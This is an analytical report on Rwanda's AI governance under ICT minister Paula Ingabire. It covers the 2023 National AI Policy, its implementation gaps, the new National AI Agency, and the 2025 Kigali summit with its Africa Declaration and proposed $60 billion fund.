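# Rwanda's ICT ministry under Paula Ingabire and the 2025 Global AI Summit on Africa

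## Paula Ingabire, her ministry and the bodies it works with

Rwanda's government has put information and communication technology (ICT) at the centre of its development plans since 2000. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) writes the country's policy on telecommunications, digital government and artificial intelligence. Paula Ingabire has headed it since October 2018. Under her, the ministry produced the National AI Policy, which the Cabinet approved in April 2023, and co-hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025.

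Rwanda works on AI through the ICT ministry, which Ingabire runs, and through two other bodies. The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda) is a technology policy centre in Kigali, hosted by the ministry and part of a World Economic Forum network. Smart Africa is an alliance of some 40 African states. Ingabire coordinated its creation, and President Paul Kagame chairs its board. Because these bodies overlap, it can be hard to tell how much of an African AI initiative from Kigali is Rwandan state policy and how much is the work of a wider group.

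### What the ministry does and what it leaves to others

Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) is mainly a policy ministry, and other bodies do most of the licensing, building and policing. Its *About The Ministry* page gives its mission as developing and coordinating national policies and programmes on information technology, communication and innovation, with the goal of economic growth and poverty reduction. Its *Mandate* page adds monitoring and evaluating those policies. Ingabire oversees minister of state Yves Iradukunda, permanent secretary Eraste Rurangwa, and directorates for digital transformation and for innovation and emerging technologies.

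The Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA) regulates the private companies in ICT, as well as energy, water and transport, and MINICT oversees policy for the ICT part, according to *Switching on Smart Rwanda* (2021), a case study by the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. RURA licenses operators, enforces the terms of their licences, manages the radio spectrum and advises the ministry. Rwanda also lets companies try out new services on the public for a year, renewable once, without needing a licence. The trials cannot cover the whole country, and the number of customers is capped. The ITU credits this arrangement with helping drone-based and AI-driven health services to develop.

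The Rwanda Information Society Authority (RISA) handles work where the public sector is the customer. *Law N°02/2017 of 18/02/2017 Establishing Rwanda Information Society Authority* (Rwanda's Official Gazette, 2017) lists implementing national ICT policies and programmes first among RISA's tasks. The law gives RISA legal personality and financial autonomy, but the president appoints its seven board members and it works under a performance contract. One of RISA's flagship projects is Irembo, an online portal where citizens apply and pay for government services.

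The other two bodies have narrower roles. The National Cyber Security Authority oversees the country's cybersecurity rules and houses the national incident response team and the Data Protection Office, which Rurangwa headed before moving to the ministry in September 2025. The Rwanda Development Board is the government's agency for attracting and helping investors. It was a partner in Irembo and used to run national programmes on e-government and cybersecurity.

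ITU praised the "high level of coordination" in Rwanda and found that the country's policies complemented one another. These findings deserve some caution because the case study leans on the institutions' accounts of themselves. It drew on a questionnaire and on interviews with people from the regulator, a ministry and the private sector or a consumer group. ARTICLE 19, a London-based organisation that campaigns for free expression, was less satisfied with the regulator's position. In *Rwanda* (2018), its analysis of the 2016 ICT law, it called for an open and democratic process for appointing the regulator's members, and for members independent of political parties and commercial interests.

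In June 2026 Ingabire told The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, that AI work was spread across several institutions, "none holding a single mandate" to push it through at national scale. This was her argument for the National AI Agency, which the Cabinet approved on 8 June. The ITU looked mostly at telecoms regulation, and the good coordination there evidently did not extend to AI.

### Ingabire's career

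Ingabire studied computer engineering and information technology at the Kigali Institute of Science and Technology, now part of the University of Rwanda, and later earned a master's degree in system design and management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She spent her early career in the institutions she now deals with. According to the World Economic Forum's *Paula Ingabire*, she led the national e-government and cybersecurity programmes at the Rwanda Development Board. She also coordinated Kigali Innovation City, a flagship government project meant to bring technology companies, researchers and investors from across Africa together in the capital.

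Her third job of that period, coordinating the creation of Smart Africa, gave her contacts well outside Rwanda before she entered the Cabinet. She now sits on the World Economic Forum's board of trustees and on the advisory board of its global network of Fourth Industrial Revolution centres, which includes her own ministry's centre.

Ingabire was still minister eight years after her appointment, so the same person has overseen the AI policy from drafting to delivery. The latest dated report of her in office is allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a reprint from The New Times. It covers her speech as minister on 21 October 2026 at a meeting of 10,000 people with President Kagame at Kigali's BK Arena.

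### What she says about AI

In a podcast interview released on 15 April, most likely in 2025, Ingabire named five things that a country needs before AI can succeed: data, skills, compute (the processors and data centres that run AI models), a regulatory environment and use cases (Kagina, *Minister Ingabire urges innovators to build AI solutions with values, ethics*). Most of these concern capacity, and she includes regulation as a condition for adoption.

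Of the five, she has emphasised skills most. At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025, on a panel with ministers from Nigeria, Togo and Ghana, she said that talent made up "maybe 60 per cent" of what Rwanda's policy and strategy focused on, as The New Times (2025) reported. She reasoned that Rwanda cannot build its own solutions to local problems without people who can build and use AI models.

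At the same event, she used farming to make her case for African-language models. Rwanda was considering AI tools that would give farmers early warnings, along with information from satellites and soil data. These tools are of little use to farmers who cannot read the advice, so the government had been working with startups on a model for Kinyarwanda, the national language. Ingabire said they had raised its accuracy from about 16 per cent to about 86 per cent in roughly eight months. The report does not identify the test used. The figures suggest fast progress from a very low start, but I would not treat them as a measure of how well the model serves farmers.

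Ingabire calls for wider access to AI at international meetings. At the Doha Forum in 2024 she stressed inclusive AI policies and partnerships as a way to overcome Africa's digital divide, according to the Embassy of Rwanda in Qatar's *Minister Paula Ingabire Highlights AI's Role in Driving Economic Growth*. She made a similar appeal at Davos. In Rwanda itself, broadband has reached far more people than use the internet. The ITU's 2021 case study put broadband coverage at 99.9 per cent, but a government baseline for 2018 showed only about 22 per cent of the population using the internet.

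By 2026 her emphasis had moved from preparation to results. She told The New Times that June that "readiness is not the same as delivery" and listed five obstacles to AI in Rwanda: slow implementation, too little usable data, too little computing infrastructure, difficulty in attracting talent and a shortage of investment. Her earlier list also included data, skills and compute, but it had regulation and use cases instead of implementation and investment. Two interviews are limited evidence, but the change fits a government that has written its policy and now has to pay for it.

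She also said that access to AI infrastructure, talent and investment was becoming "fiercely competitive", and that the countries that moved early would capture the industries and the well-paid jobs. This is in slight tension with her appeals for inclusion, since early movers gain partly at the expense of others. In October 2026 she gave young Rwandans the more modest advice to use the internet to learn skills, saying that technology can help a tailor or a farmer as much as a programmer.

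### C4IR Rwanda

The ministry and the World Economic Forum jointly founded the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda). They signed the agreement in January 2020 and formally launched the centre on 31 March 2022, with Kagame officiating. The World Economic Forum's *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022) describes it as the first such centre in Africa, in a network that then had 15. Crystal Rugege is its managing director. The Forum's directory entry, *C4IR Rwanda*, lists MINICT as the host institution. The centre is therefore better understood as a Rwandan policy body with a foreign partner than as an independent think tank, despite its international brand.

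The centre brings officials, companies, academics and civil society groups together to draft rules for new technologies and then test them. It has concentrated on AI and data. It played a leading part in Rwanda's data protection law and worked on the National AI Policy with the ministry and the German development agency GIZ, as the World Economic Forum's *Rwanda's AI strategy* recounts. Alain Ndayishimiye, then a project lead at the centre, said in *Inside Rwanda's Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution*, on the ministry's website, that the law was meant to attract data-driven companies as well as protect privacy, and that Rwanda should share in the benefit if a firm like Facebook trained its algorithms there.

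In 2022 the healthcare company Babylon was testing AI triage software in Rwandan call centres that handled over 4,000 medical consultations a day. The software helps nurses to question patients and direct them to the right care. This early pilot adopted a set of rules for medical chatbots that the Forum had developed.

The clearest funding record is for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme inside the centre that takes AI tools from trial to wide use. Ingabire and Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation signed a memorandum for it during the Kigali summit in April 2025. Devex's *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa* put the partnership at $7.5 million over three years. The Gates Foundation's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) records a commitment of $7,374,838 to the centre in November 2025, over 34 months, for work on maternal health, farming and learning. The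 commitment came within seven months of the announcement, but it does not show that the money has been spent.

The grant for the hub is temporary. C4IR Rwanda has advertised for a *Head, Strategic Partnerships & Resource Mobilization* to raise more money through grants, co-financing and social investment from donors, development finance institutions and companies. The need for such funding is familiar in Rwandan technology policy. In its ICT Hub Strategy, as the ITU summarised it, the government conceded that the private sector was still too small for the ICT sector to manage without government and donor funding.

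The centre's role has also narrowed, at least as the minister describes it. At its launch she told The New Times that it was a "do-tank" rather than a think-tank. In 2026 she described it as a platform for policy, coordination and regulatory experiments, and assigned large-scale implementation to the new National AI Agency.

### Smart Africa and the African Union

The Smart Africa alliance began at the Transform Africa Summit in Kigali in 2013. Seven countries adopted its founding text, the Smart Africa Manifesto: Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) traces the alliance to that meeting and its aim of better connectivity and more partnerships between governments and companies. African heads of state later endorsed the manifesto at an African Union summit, according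 to *Malabo, 27 June 2014* on Paul Kagame's website (2014).

Smart Africa has grown much larger since then. Wiaterek and colleagues counted 40 member countries in May 2025. According to a Smart Africa press release that November, allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), the board included 42 heads of state, an African Union commissioner, the head of the ITU, and representatives of companies and development partners. Kagame chairs the board, and Lacina Koné is the organisation's director general. The same release announced the Africa AI Council, a 15-member advisory body.

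The chairmanship gives Rwanda a prominent place in the alliance but not control of it. Other governments also hold senior positions. Tatenda Mavetera, Zimbabwe's ICT minister, won a two-year term as chair of its council of ICT ministers, according to Africa News Agency's *Digital* (2025). Rwanda's more lasting advantage may be people. Olivier Twagirayezu spent five years at Smart Africa, became director of the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub in 2025, and moved to the National AI Agency as chief operations officer in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

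Smart Africa is not part of the African Union (AU), which has its own AI strategy. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) records that the AU's Executive Council adopted it in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024, after technical support from UNESCO. The document presents AI as a means to economic and social development and to a cultural renaissance, favours ethical and equitable use, and calls on member states to take a unified approach in their national policies. It has little legal weight because it is a strategy, not a treaty, and states do not ratify it. Arthur-Mensah, in *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*, described it as providing guidelines. Rwanda's Cabinet had approved its own AI policy fifteen months before the AU adopted the strategy.

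## What the 2023 National AI Policy says and what has been done

Rwanda's Cabinet approved the national AI policy in April 2023. It covers five years, from the 2023/24 financial year to 2027/28. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) wrote it with RURA, the utilities regulator, and with support from GIZ, C4IR Rwanda and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. According to the ministry's published summary, *The National AI Policy*, they consulted more than 120 people in eight workshops, ran eight surveys, held interviews, and assessed the strengths and weaknesses of Rwanda's AI sector.

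### Six priority areas

The policy has six priority areas and 14 recommendations. Skills, infrastructure and data are "enablers", the conditions for any AI project. Public-sector adoption and private-sector adoption are "accelerators", and ethical guidelines are the only "safeguard".

| Group | Priority area | Recommendations | Activities | Main lead institutions | Example of an indicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
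| Enabler | Skills and AI literacy | 4 | 21 | Ministry of Education, MINICT, Responsible AI Office | Professionals trained in data and AI skills |
| Enabler | Infrastructure and compute | 2 | 18 | RISA, Rwanda Development Board | Change in the cost of cloud services |
| Enabler | Data | 1 | 7 | MINICT, C4IR Rwanda | Size of open, AI-ready datasets |
| Accelerator | Public-sector adoption | 3 | 10 | MINICT, C4IR Rwanda, RISA | AI tools in use in government |
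| Accelerator | Private-sector adoption | 2 | 12 | MINICT, C4IR Rwanda | Value of AI-related venture capital |
| Safeguard | Ethical guidelines | 2 | 7 | RURA | Companies using the guidelines to evaluate products |

The skills activities start in primary school. The Ministry of Education is to write AI modules for the national curriculum, train teachers and set up technology labs in schools. Employers who retrain their staff would get tax relief and grants, and a special visa would help attract foreign specialists. The plan also includes a survey of how ready the country is for cloud computing and a study of whether Rwanda could host a very large data centre for the whole continent. A task force of government and business is to draft rules for sharing data.

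For the public sector, the plan includes guidelines for buying AI systems and a fund to share the risk of AI research in ministries. For companies, a task force is to choose five "National AI Projects" with a strong social or economic return, and the ministry and C4IR Rwanda would then build a proof of concept for each. Another fund would invest in AI startups alongside private investors.

Most of the indicators are simple counts, and the summary gives no targets for them. The number of trained professionals, for example, can rise every year even if the training is poor.

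The policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, according to a New Times article that allAfrica republished in May 2023. At least $1.2 million of that, less than 2 per cent, was already funded or budgeted. The government expected AI to be worth up to $589 million in Rwanda over the same period.

### How much of the policy concerns skills

Ingabire has said that "70 per cent of the policy is focused on skills". According to Nkurunziza (2026), in *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*, she said this at the policy's launch. She added that the focus was intentional, because without the right skills Rwanda could not support the industry or the changes it would bring. Others have since repeated the figure as a fact about the document.

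The published plan does not support it. Activities 1 to 21 come under skills, which is 28 per cent of the 75 activities. The numbering stops at 73 because the summary uses 49 and 50 twice. Four of the 14 recommendations, or 29 per cent, concern skills.

A more generous count would include ten activities in the other five areas that consist mainly of workshops, capacity building or skills planning, such as courses for procurement officers and training for regulators. Adding them brings the total to 31 of 75, or about 41 per cent.

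Money could explain the rest, since scholarships and school laboratories cost far more than guidelines. This is unconfirmed, because the published summary leaves out the full policy's budget. Ingabire's own figure has also varied. In Paris in February 2025 she said "maybe 60 per cent". Her number is best taken as emphasis. Skills are the largest of the six areas, but they do not make up most of the plan.

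### Ethical guidelines and binding law

The safeguard consists mainly of RURA's *Guidelines on the Ethical Development and Implementation of AI*. Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at MINICT, outlined their five principles in a June 2024 allAfrica report. AI systems should do good (beneficence), avoid harm (non-maleficence), leave people in control (autonomy), treat them fairly (justice) and be open about how they work (explicability).

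To put these principles into practice, government bodies would add AI ethics to the duties of their digital departments, creating a network of ethics officers. RURA would run regulatory sandboxes, where developers test AI products in controlled conditions, and bring other regulators together to discuss guidelines for their sectors. It would also consult the public every year and revise the guidelines every three years.

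None of this puts a legal duty on a company. Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, writes in an opinion piece, allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), that the five principles are policy commitments, not statutory duties. He gives the example of imported cars with self-driving hardware, which dealers in Rwanda already sell although nobody has certified the self-driving features for local use. If a driver switched one on and it caused a crash, it would be unclear under Rwandan law who was liable. Mugisha wants an AI Act that requires both developers and deployers of high-risk systems to assess the risks continuously.

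The binding rules come from more general laws, which are set out in the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) by CIPIT, a law and technology research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya. The most important is the data protection law of October 2021. Organisations that handle the personal data of people in Rwanda, including foreign ones, must process it lawfully and fairly, register with the National Cyber Security Authority, and get the authority's permission to store the data abroad. The storage rule affects AI developers in Rwanda because they often rent computing power from foreign cloud companies. The 2016 ICT law and the constitutional rights to equality and privacy also apply.

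CIPIT found no dedicated AI statute in July 2026, and Mugisha was still calling for one in November. A company that uses AI without personal data therefore has no AI-specific legal duties in Rwanda.

### The AI office, the council and the index

The policy proposed three new arrangements to steer and measure the work, with differing results. The first was a Responsible AI Office inside MINICT, to be set up within a year to coordinate the plan and monitor progress. Muvunyi said in June 2024 that the ministry had established an AI office, and in 2026 the news site iAfrica reported that the new National AI Agency was taking over the office's responsibilities. These accounts suggest that the office existed, but neither names its head or gives its staff or budget. CIPIT also describes the office as established, but cites the 2023 policy, which only recommends it.

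Little is public about the office's results. The OECD's database entry on the policy, *The National AI Policy* (2025), lists the office as responsible for monitoring and evaluation. As of December 2025, the entry recorded that no evaluation had yet taken place.

The second was a Presidential Council on AI, in which academics and industry leaders would advise the government and companies. It appears in the recommendations, but the published implementation plan includes no activity to set it up, and no institution is responsible for it. Ingabire did not mention it when she listed the groundwork for the agency in 2026. The government may well never have created the council, although no source reports a decision to drop it.

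The third was an annual AI readiness index, which C4IR Rwanda was to develop. A readiness and maturity framework dates from October 2022, before the Cabinet approved the policy, and the ministry's page *Artificial Intelligence* lists the index among C4IR Rwanda's ongoing projects. But CIPIT found no published results comparing one round with the next. Without them, outsiders cannot use the government's index to check whether Rwanda's AI readiness has improved since 2022.

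The plan also used Rwanda's rank in a well-known international index as a measure of success. In June 2026 Ingabire told The New Times that Rwanda was among Africa's leaders in AI readiness, but she didn't name an index or give a rank.

### Projects and partners

When Ingabire launched the policy in June 2023, she promised that the government would "walk the talk" and gave two examples, allAfrica reported: early weather warnings for farmers and better bus routes and timetables in Kigali. Twenty months later, in Paris, she said the government was still looking at the farming tool. She also said an AI tool that helps community health workers diagnose patients reduced referrals, though The New Times reported no figures.

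The largest programme with a known budget is the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub at C4IR Rwanda. Minister of state Yves Iradukunda told senators in October 2025 that its funding from the Gates Foundation had more than doubled to $17.5 million, or about 25 billion Rwandan francs. The increase is large compared with the policy's $76.5 million cost, although it is unclear how much of the hub's work was in the original plan. The grant the foundation recorded in November covers less than half of the new total.

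The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) describes five flagship projects:

- a telemedicine service from Irembo, with AI triage and advice in Kinyarwanda, which also works by voice call and text message
- a system for Rwanda Medical Supply that forecasts demand for medicines and compares suppliers' prices
- ultrasound tools that let nurses and midwives with little training estimate the age of a pregnancy and spot high-risk cases
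- farming advice for smallholders by WhatsApp, text message, recorded voice and local agents
- software that marks photographed English and mathematics answers from the first five years of primary school

The list does not include Kigali's buses. Iradukunda expected the first applications to be operational in 2026. In June 2026, allAfrica still described the hub as supporting the development of these tools and said it was funded by "partners such as" the Gates Foundation. Neither report gives the number of patients, farmers or pupils using the tools.

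Even less is known about the Kinyarwanda language model that Ingabire praised in Paris. She did not name it, and its 86 per cent accuracy could refer to recognising speech, translating sentences or answering questions. The same score could be good for one of these tasks and poor for another.

Rwanda has also turned to a foreign AI company. On 17 February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a three-year memorandum of understanding with the government. It covers three areas:

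- **Health:** support for the Ministry of Health's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work to reduce malaria and maternal deaths.
- **Government software:** Claude and its coding tool for public-sector developers, with training and credits to pay for use.
- **Education:** an agreement from late 2025 that included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants and a learning assistant for eight African countries.

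The ministry's account, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, covers the same areas and stresses country ownership. Neither statement gives the agreement's value or says who will pay for the tools when the credits and licences run out. The memorandum gives Rwanda quick access to a leading model of a kind that Rwandan startups could not build soon. It does less for the policy's aim of making Rwanda a centre of AI research.

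The World Bank's Digital and AI Compact is at an earlier stage. The bank organised an event where officials, donors and companies discussed goals for data infrastructure, skills and local AI products. Ingabire called the compact a "shared roadmap" with coordinated investments and measurable outcomes, according to ITWeb's *Rwanda advances digital and AI agenda*. The ITWeb report mentions no sums, so for now the compact is better counted as planning than funding.

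Some parts of the policy have progressed further. In May 2025 the Cabinet approved a National Data Sharing Policy, under which public institutions sign legally binding agreements to exchange data. The International Science Council (2026) reports that the University of Rwanda has added AI and machine learning to its courses and trains postgraduates at a data science centre. The data policy and the university training both follow closely from activities in the 2023 plan.

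### The National AI Agency

The Cabinet approved the National AI Agency on 8 June 2026 to speed up AI development, adoption, investment and governance. Its mandate covers government services, research, skills, ethics and safety, industry, commercialisation and international partnerships. Ingabire described it as the country's "central engine" for putting AI into practice.

At first it had a mandate, but Nkurunziza reported that its structure, operations and timetable were not yet public. allAfrica reported that President Kagame appointed three senior officials on 27 October. Olivier Twagirayezu took charge of operations and Robert Kayinamura of strategy and partnerships. Jessica Ingabire, who has a master's degree in technology and policy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once worked as an analyst in the president's office, became chief delivery officer. allAfrica's report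 does not mention a chief executive or a budget.

The agency's legal powers are also unclear. Mugisha thinks its mandate favours promotion over enforcement, so it can bring people together and guide strategy but may not be able to make a company comply. RISA, by comparison, has a 2017 law that defines its tasks and legal status. None of the reports on the agency mentions a similar law. If the agency gains enforcement powers, it will have to police an industry it is also supposed to promote.

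The New Times generally supports the project, but its editorial *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (allAfrica, 2026) warned against bureaucracy that duplicates existing work. The ministry responds that the agency will coordinate and will not replace C4IR Rwanda or compete with startups. That is reasonable in principle, but RISA, RURA, C4IR Rwanda and MINICT all lead activities under the 2023 plan, and the government has not published a new division of work.

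### Specialists, compute and data

Critics mostly accept the policy's aims but complain about its delivery. Carl Mabuka, who helps run a software company, wrote on allAfrica in June 2026 that he had once needed someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda. He could think of only two people in Kigali able to do it, and both were fully booked for the year. He also pointed out that a good engineer can earn as much in a month from a company in Berlin as a local contract pays in a quarter. Mabuka admits that his company would benefit from a larger pool of talent, and his evidence is anecdotal. But the UN Development Programme's *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation* (2026) similarly found that highly skilled AI professionals remain few compared with demand.

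The policy takes a mixed position on people leaving. Its "skills export" indicator counts AI professionals trained in Rwanda who go on to work for employers abroad, whether they move or work remotely from Rwanda. Mabuka's engineer with a job in Berlin would count as a success under this indicator.

Computing power is a clearer failure so far. The 2023 policy recognised that startups struggled to get it. Three years later, UNDP found that startups and universities still often relied on expensive foreign cloud services because Rwanda had few of the graphics processors used to train AI models. Samuel Mizero, founder of the coding startup UMVA AI, told The New Times in August 2026 that electricity costs were also a problem. Esther Kunda, the ministry's director general for innovation and emerging technologies, agreed that access to high-performance computing was among the biggest constraints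 on small companies. She said in the same report, on allAfrica, that the agency would coordinate shared computing and data-centre capacity so that companies would not each have to buy their own, but she gave no date, size or budget.

Progress on data is harder to judge. Jean Marc Ntirushwa's company is developing Incuti AI, a tool that digitizes handwritten text for Kinyarwanda speakers. He said institutions often refused access to paper records because they were confidential. The data sharing policy may not help him, since it covers exchanges between public institutions, with plans to include private companies later. Some refusals may also be justified, since old records can contain personal information.

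UNDP's recommendations suggest that delivery has been slow. In April 2026 it urged Rwanda to put the policy's implementation plan into operation, create a fund for AI companies and write AI guidelines for individual sectors. The 2023 plan already contained versions of the last two. The government largely accepts this criticism, since slow implementation is one of the problems that Ingabire wants the agency to solve.

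### Was Rwanda first in Africa?

Rwanda's 2023 National AI Policy came after national AI strategies from Mauritius in 2018 and Egypt in 2021. Supporters still often call Rwanda the first African country with a national AI policy, and iAfrica calls it the first with a "comprehensive" one. The claim holds only if a policy is different from a strategy, and there is little difference here because Rwanda's document has a vision, objectives and an implementation plan, much as a strategy would.

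The headline of *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026), on iAfrica, calls Rwanda the first African country with a dedicated AI institution. This claim is even weaker, because Egypt set up a National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and Nigeria opened its National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in 2020. Rwanda can argue that a standalone agency is different, since Egypt's council is a coordinating body and Nigeria's centre is part of the country's information technology agency, but both are still institutions dedicated to AI. Reports of the Cabinet's decision in The New Times made the more defensible claim that the agency was Rwanda's first such institution.

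Rwanda adopted its AI policy early but is not clearly ahead of other African countries. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) placed Egypt and Ethiopia first for overall AI policy maturity, citing national councils, measurable milestones and growing investment.

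## The Kigali summit and the Africa Declaration

The first Global AI Summit on Africa took place at the Kigali Convention Centre on 3 and 4 April 2025, two years after Rwanda's Cabinet approved the National AI Policy. C4IR Rwanda and MINICT hosted it with the World Economic Forum, under the theme "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend". Its main outcome was the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, a short set of commitments by African governments that includes a planned $60 billion fund.

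### Speakers and attendance

President Paul Kagame shared the main panel with President Faure Gnassingbé of Togo and Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chair of the African Union Commission. Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of the data-centre company Cassava Technologies, joined them. The programme in C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) also lists speakers from Oracle and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, and remarks by Bill Gates and by Sam Altman of OpenAI.

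President Kagame warned that Africa would struggle to use AI without fast internet and a stable power supply, and named the lack of common regulation as another barrier, according to The New Times' *Africa must not be left behind, Kagame tells AI Summit*.

Ingabire opened the leaders' session, sat on an earlier panel about Africa's economic prospects and signed the agreement with the Gates Foundation for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. She told the summit that innovation and regulation had to coexist, and pointed to Rwanda's ethical guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, allAfrica reported. *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025) quotes Fatmata Sesay, who heads the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in Rwanda, as saying that UNDP was supporting the government "in establishing its AI Authority". This was an early hint of the National AI Agency, which the Cabinet approved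 14 months later.

Press reports usually put attendance at over 1,000, while the organisers counted more than 2,000 delegates from at least 97 nationalities. Both figures can be right, because the organisers separately counted more than 1,000 international delegates, and some reporters may have used that number or an estimate from before the event. Ochieng's article uses both "thousands of delegates" and "more than 1,000 participants". The researcher Chinasa Okolo, who attended, put the total at almost 2,000, so the higher figure is probably the better estimate of total attendance.

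### What the declaration commits its signatories to

Smart Africa, C4IR Rwanda and the Kenyan technology company Qhala "facilitated" the declaration, in Qhala's word, but none of the three has published an account of who wrote which parts. *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* (Khoza, 2025) reports that the Gates Foundation supported the work. Crystal Rugege of C4IR Rwanda presented the text on the closing day.

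The Africa Declaration is five pages long, including the French version, according to the law firm Deneys' *A is for Africa*. Its commitments fall into seven areas, and their wording varies in strength. The table follows the English text in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Area | What the signatories "shall" do | What they only "support", "endorse" or expect |
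| --- | --- | --- |
| Talent | Train AI practitioners through schools, universities and stronger PhD programmes; teach the public about AI | Endorse an African AI Scientific Panel |
| Data | Set up a framework for open African datasets and AI models; develop rules for security and privacy | None |
| Compute | Deploy computing infrastructure in every region; give universities and startups affordable access; build regional data centres | None |
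| Market | Establish regional hubs for AI companies; adopt an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI | None |
| Investment | No action by the signatories; the fund itself "shall invest" in infrastructure, companies, skills and research | A $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" |
| Governance | "Support adopting" national policies in line with the African Union's AI strategy | Support a continental platform for sharing knowledge; promote cooperation on cross-border data |
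| Institutional cooperation | None | Endorse the Africa AI Council |

The declaration's firmest language covers some of the most expensive items. Governments "shall" build regional data centres and connect them with a continental high-speed network, which many of them could not afford alone. They only "shall support" the adoption of national AI policies, which a ministry can write fairly cheaply. The sentence on the fund doesn't specify who must set it up, so no signatory has promised to pay into it.

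The declaration has no deadlines or numerical targets apart from the $60 billion. It does not divide the costs, require governments to report on progress or give any body the power to enforce the commitments. Some terms are also vague. The declaration does not define "Africa-first" procurement, so it is unclear whether an African company reselling an American model would qualify.

The declaration contains little on the risks of advanced AI. Its guiding principles call for safeguards against harm and for privacy, transparency and human dignity, and the scientific panel would study risks among other subjects. The preamble refers to the earlier AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. But the text has no provisions on testing powerful models before release, reporting serious incidents, preventing the use of AI in cyberattacks or keeping advanced systems under human control. A panel in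 Kigali discussed an African AI Safety Institute, according to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa* (2025), but the declaration does not include it.

### Who signed and whether it binds them

AI Expo Africa's copy, which credits C4IR Rwanda as its source, lists 54 signatories: 52 states, the African Union and Smart Africa. *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025), from the NUS Centre for International Law, gives the same breakdown.

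The Carnegie Endowment (2025) and Okolo instead counted 49 countries, without listing them. Werner (2025), in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund*, wrote that all 55 African Union members had endorsed the declaration, but the list omits the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic. None of the three has given a public reason. Tanzania may still have attended the summit, since the organisers' page lists its education minister, Adolf Mkenda, among the speakers.

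It is also unclear how the organisers gathered the signatures. According to the closing clause, "ministers and officials, duly authorized" signed in Kigali on 4 April. Yet Etyang (2025), in *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at Global Summit*, reported just over 20 African leaders at the launch, including African Union officials. Less senior delegates may have signed for the other governments, or those governments may have sent their approval separately. This affects how much weight to give the number 52, because a minister who signs in person is more likely to have a budget and a plan in mind than an official who adds a country to a list.

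The declaration is best understood as a political commitment. Under international law, an agreement is a treaty if the states intended it to bind them legally, whatever they call it. The words "duly authorized" and "in witness whereof" are some evidence of that intention, because they are typical of treaties. But the text has no ratification procedure, date of entry into force or way to settle disputes, and most of its promises are too general for a court to apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration* (2025) classifies the text as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", which means that several states took part but does not settle whether the text binds them. A government that ignored the declaration would probably face no legal consequences.

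### The Africa AI Fund

The day before the declaration came out, Ingabire said on her panel that she hoped the summit would create an AI fund, through which African countries and their partners would commit to raising money for compute, talent and energy, according to allAfrica. This makes her an early public advocate of the fund, but it is not known who first proposed it. There is also no published calculation behind the $60 billion.

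Reports soon made the fund sound more advanced than it was. African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025) described a resolution "establishing" it, and the law scholar Larry Catá Backer wrote that states had pledged the money. The New Times reported that Rugege, when presenting the declaration, spoke more carefully of "ambitions to raise" the sum. The declaration supports Rugege's wording, since it lists public, private and philanthropic capital as the sources but names no government, company or foundation.

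The summit's economic forecast does not help much in judging whether $60 billion is the right amount. The organisers said in their programme that AI could inject $2.9 trillion into Africa's economy by 2030, but Semafor's *Africa’s AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda* cited an estimate that AI would raise the continent's annual GDP by 3 per cent, to $2.9 trillion. In the second claim, $2.9 trillion is the size of the whole economy, and AI would add only about $85 billion a year. CIPESA, a digital rights organisation based in Uganda, reported in *Why It’s Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* that speakers at a webinar on the eve of the summit criticised the larger prediction because African governments had not invested enough in training workers.

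News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported that the fund remained "largely on paper" nine months after the summit. It had no public timetable and no formula for dividing contributions between governments, development banks and private investors. In May 2025 a Senegalese official had predicted that nothing concrete would happen before the next African Union summit, citing a lack of transparency about how the fund would be governed. A Moroccan official was more hopeful because the fund at least had a stated cost. The News Ghana article contains some errors, including naming the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a signatory, but its account of the fund is consistent with what the declaration leaves out. As of December 2026, the fund still has no publicly known contributor, host institution or manager.

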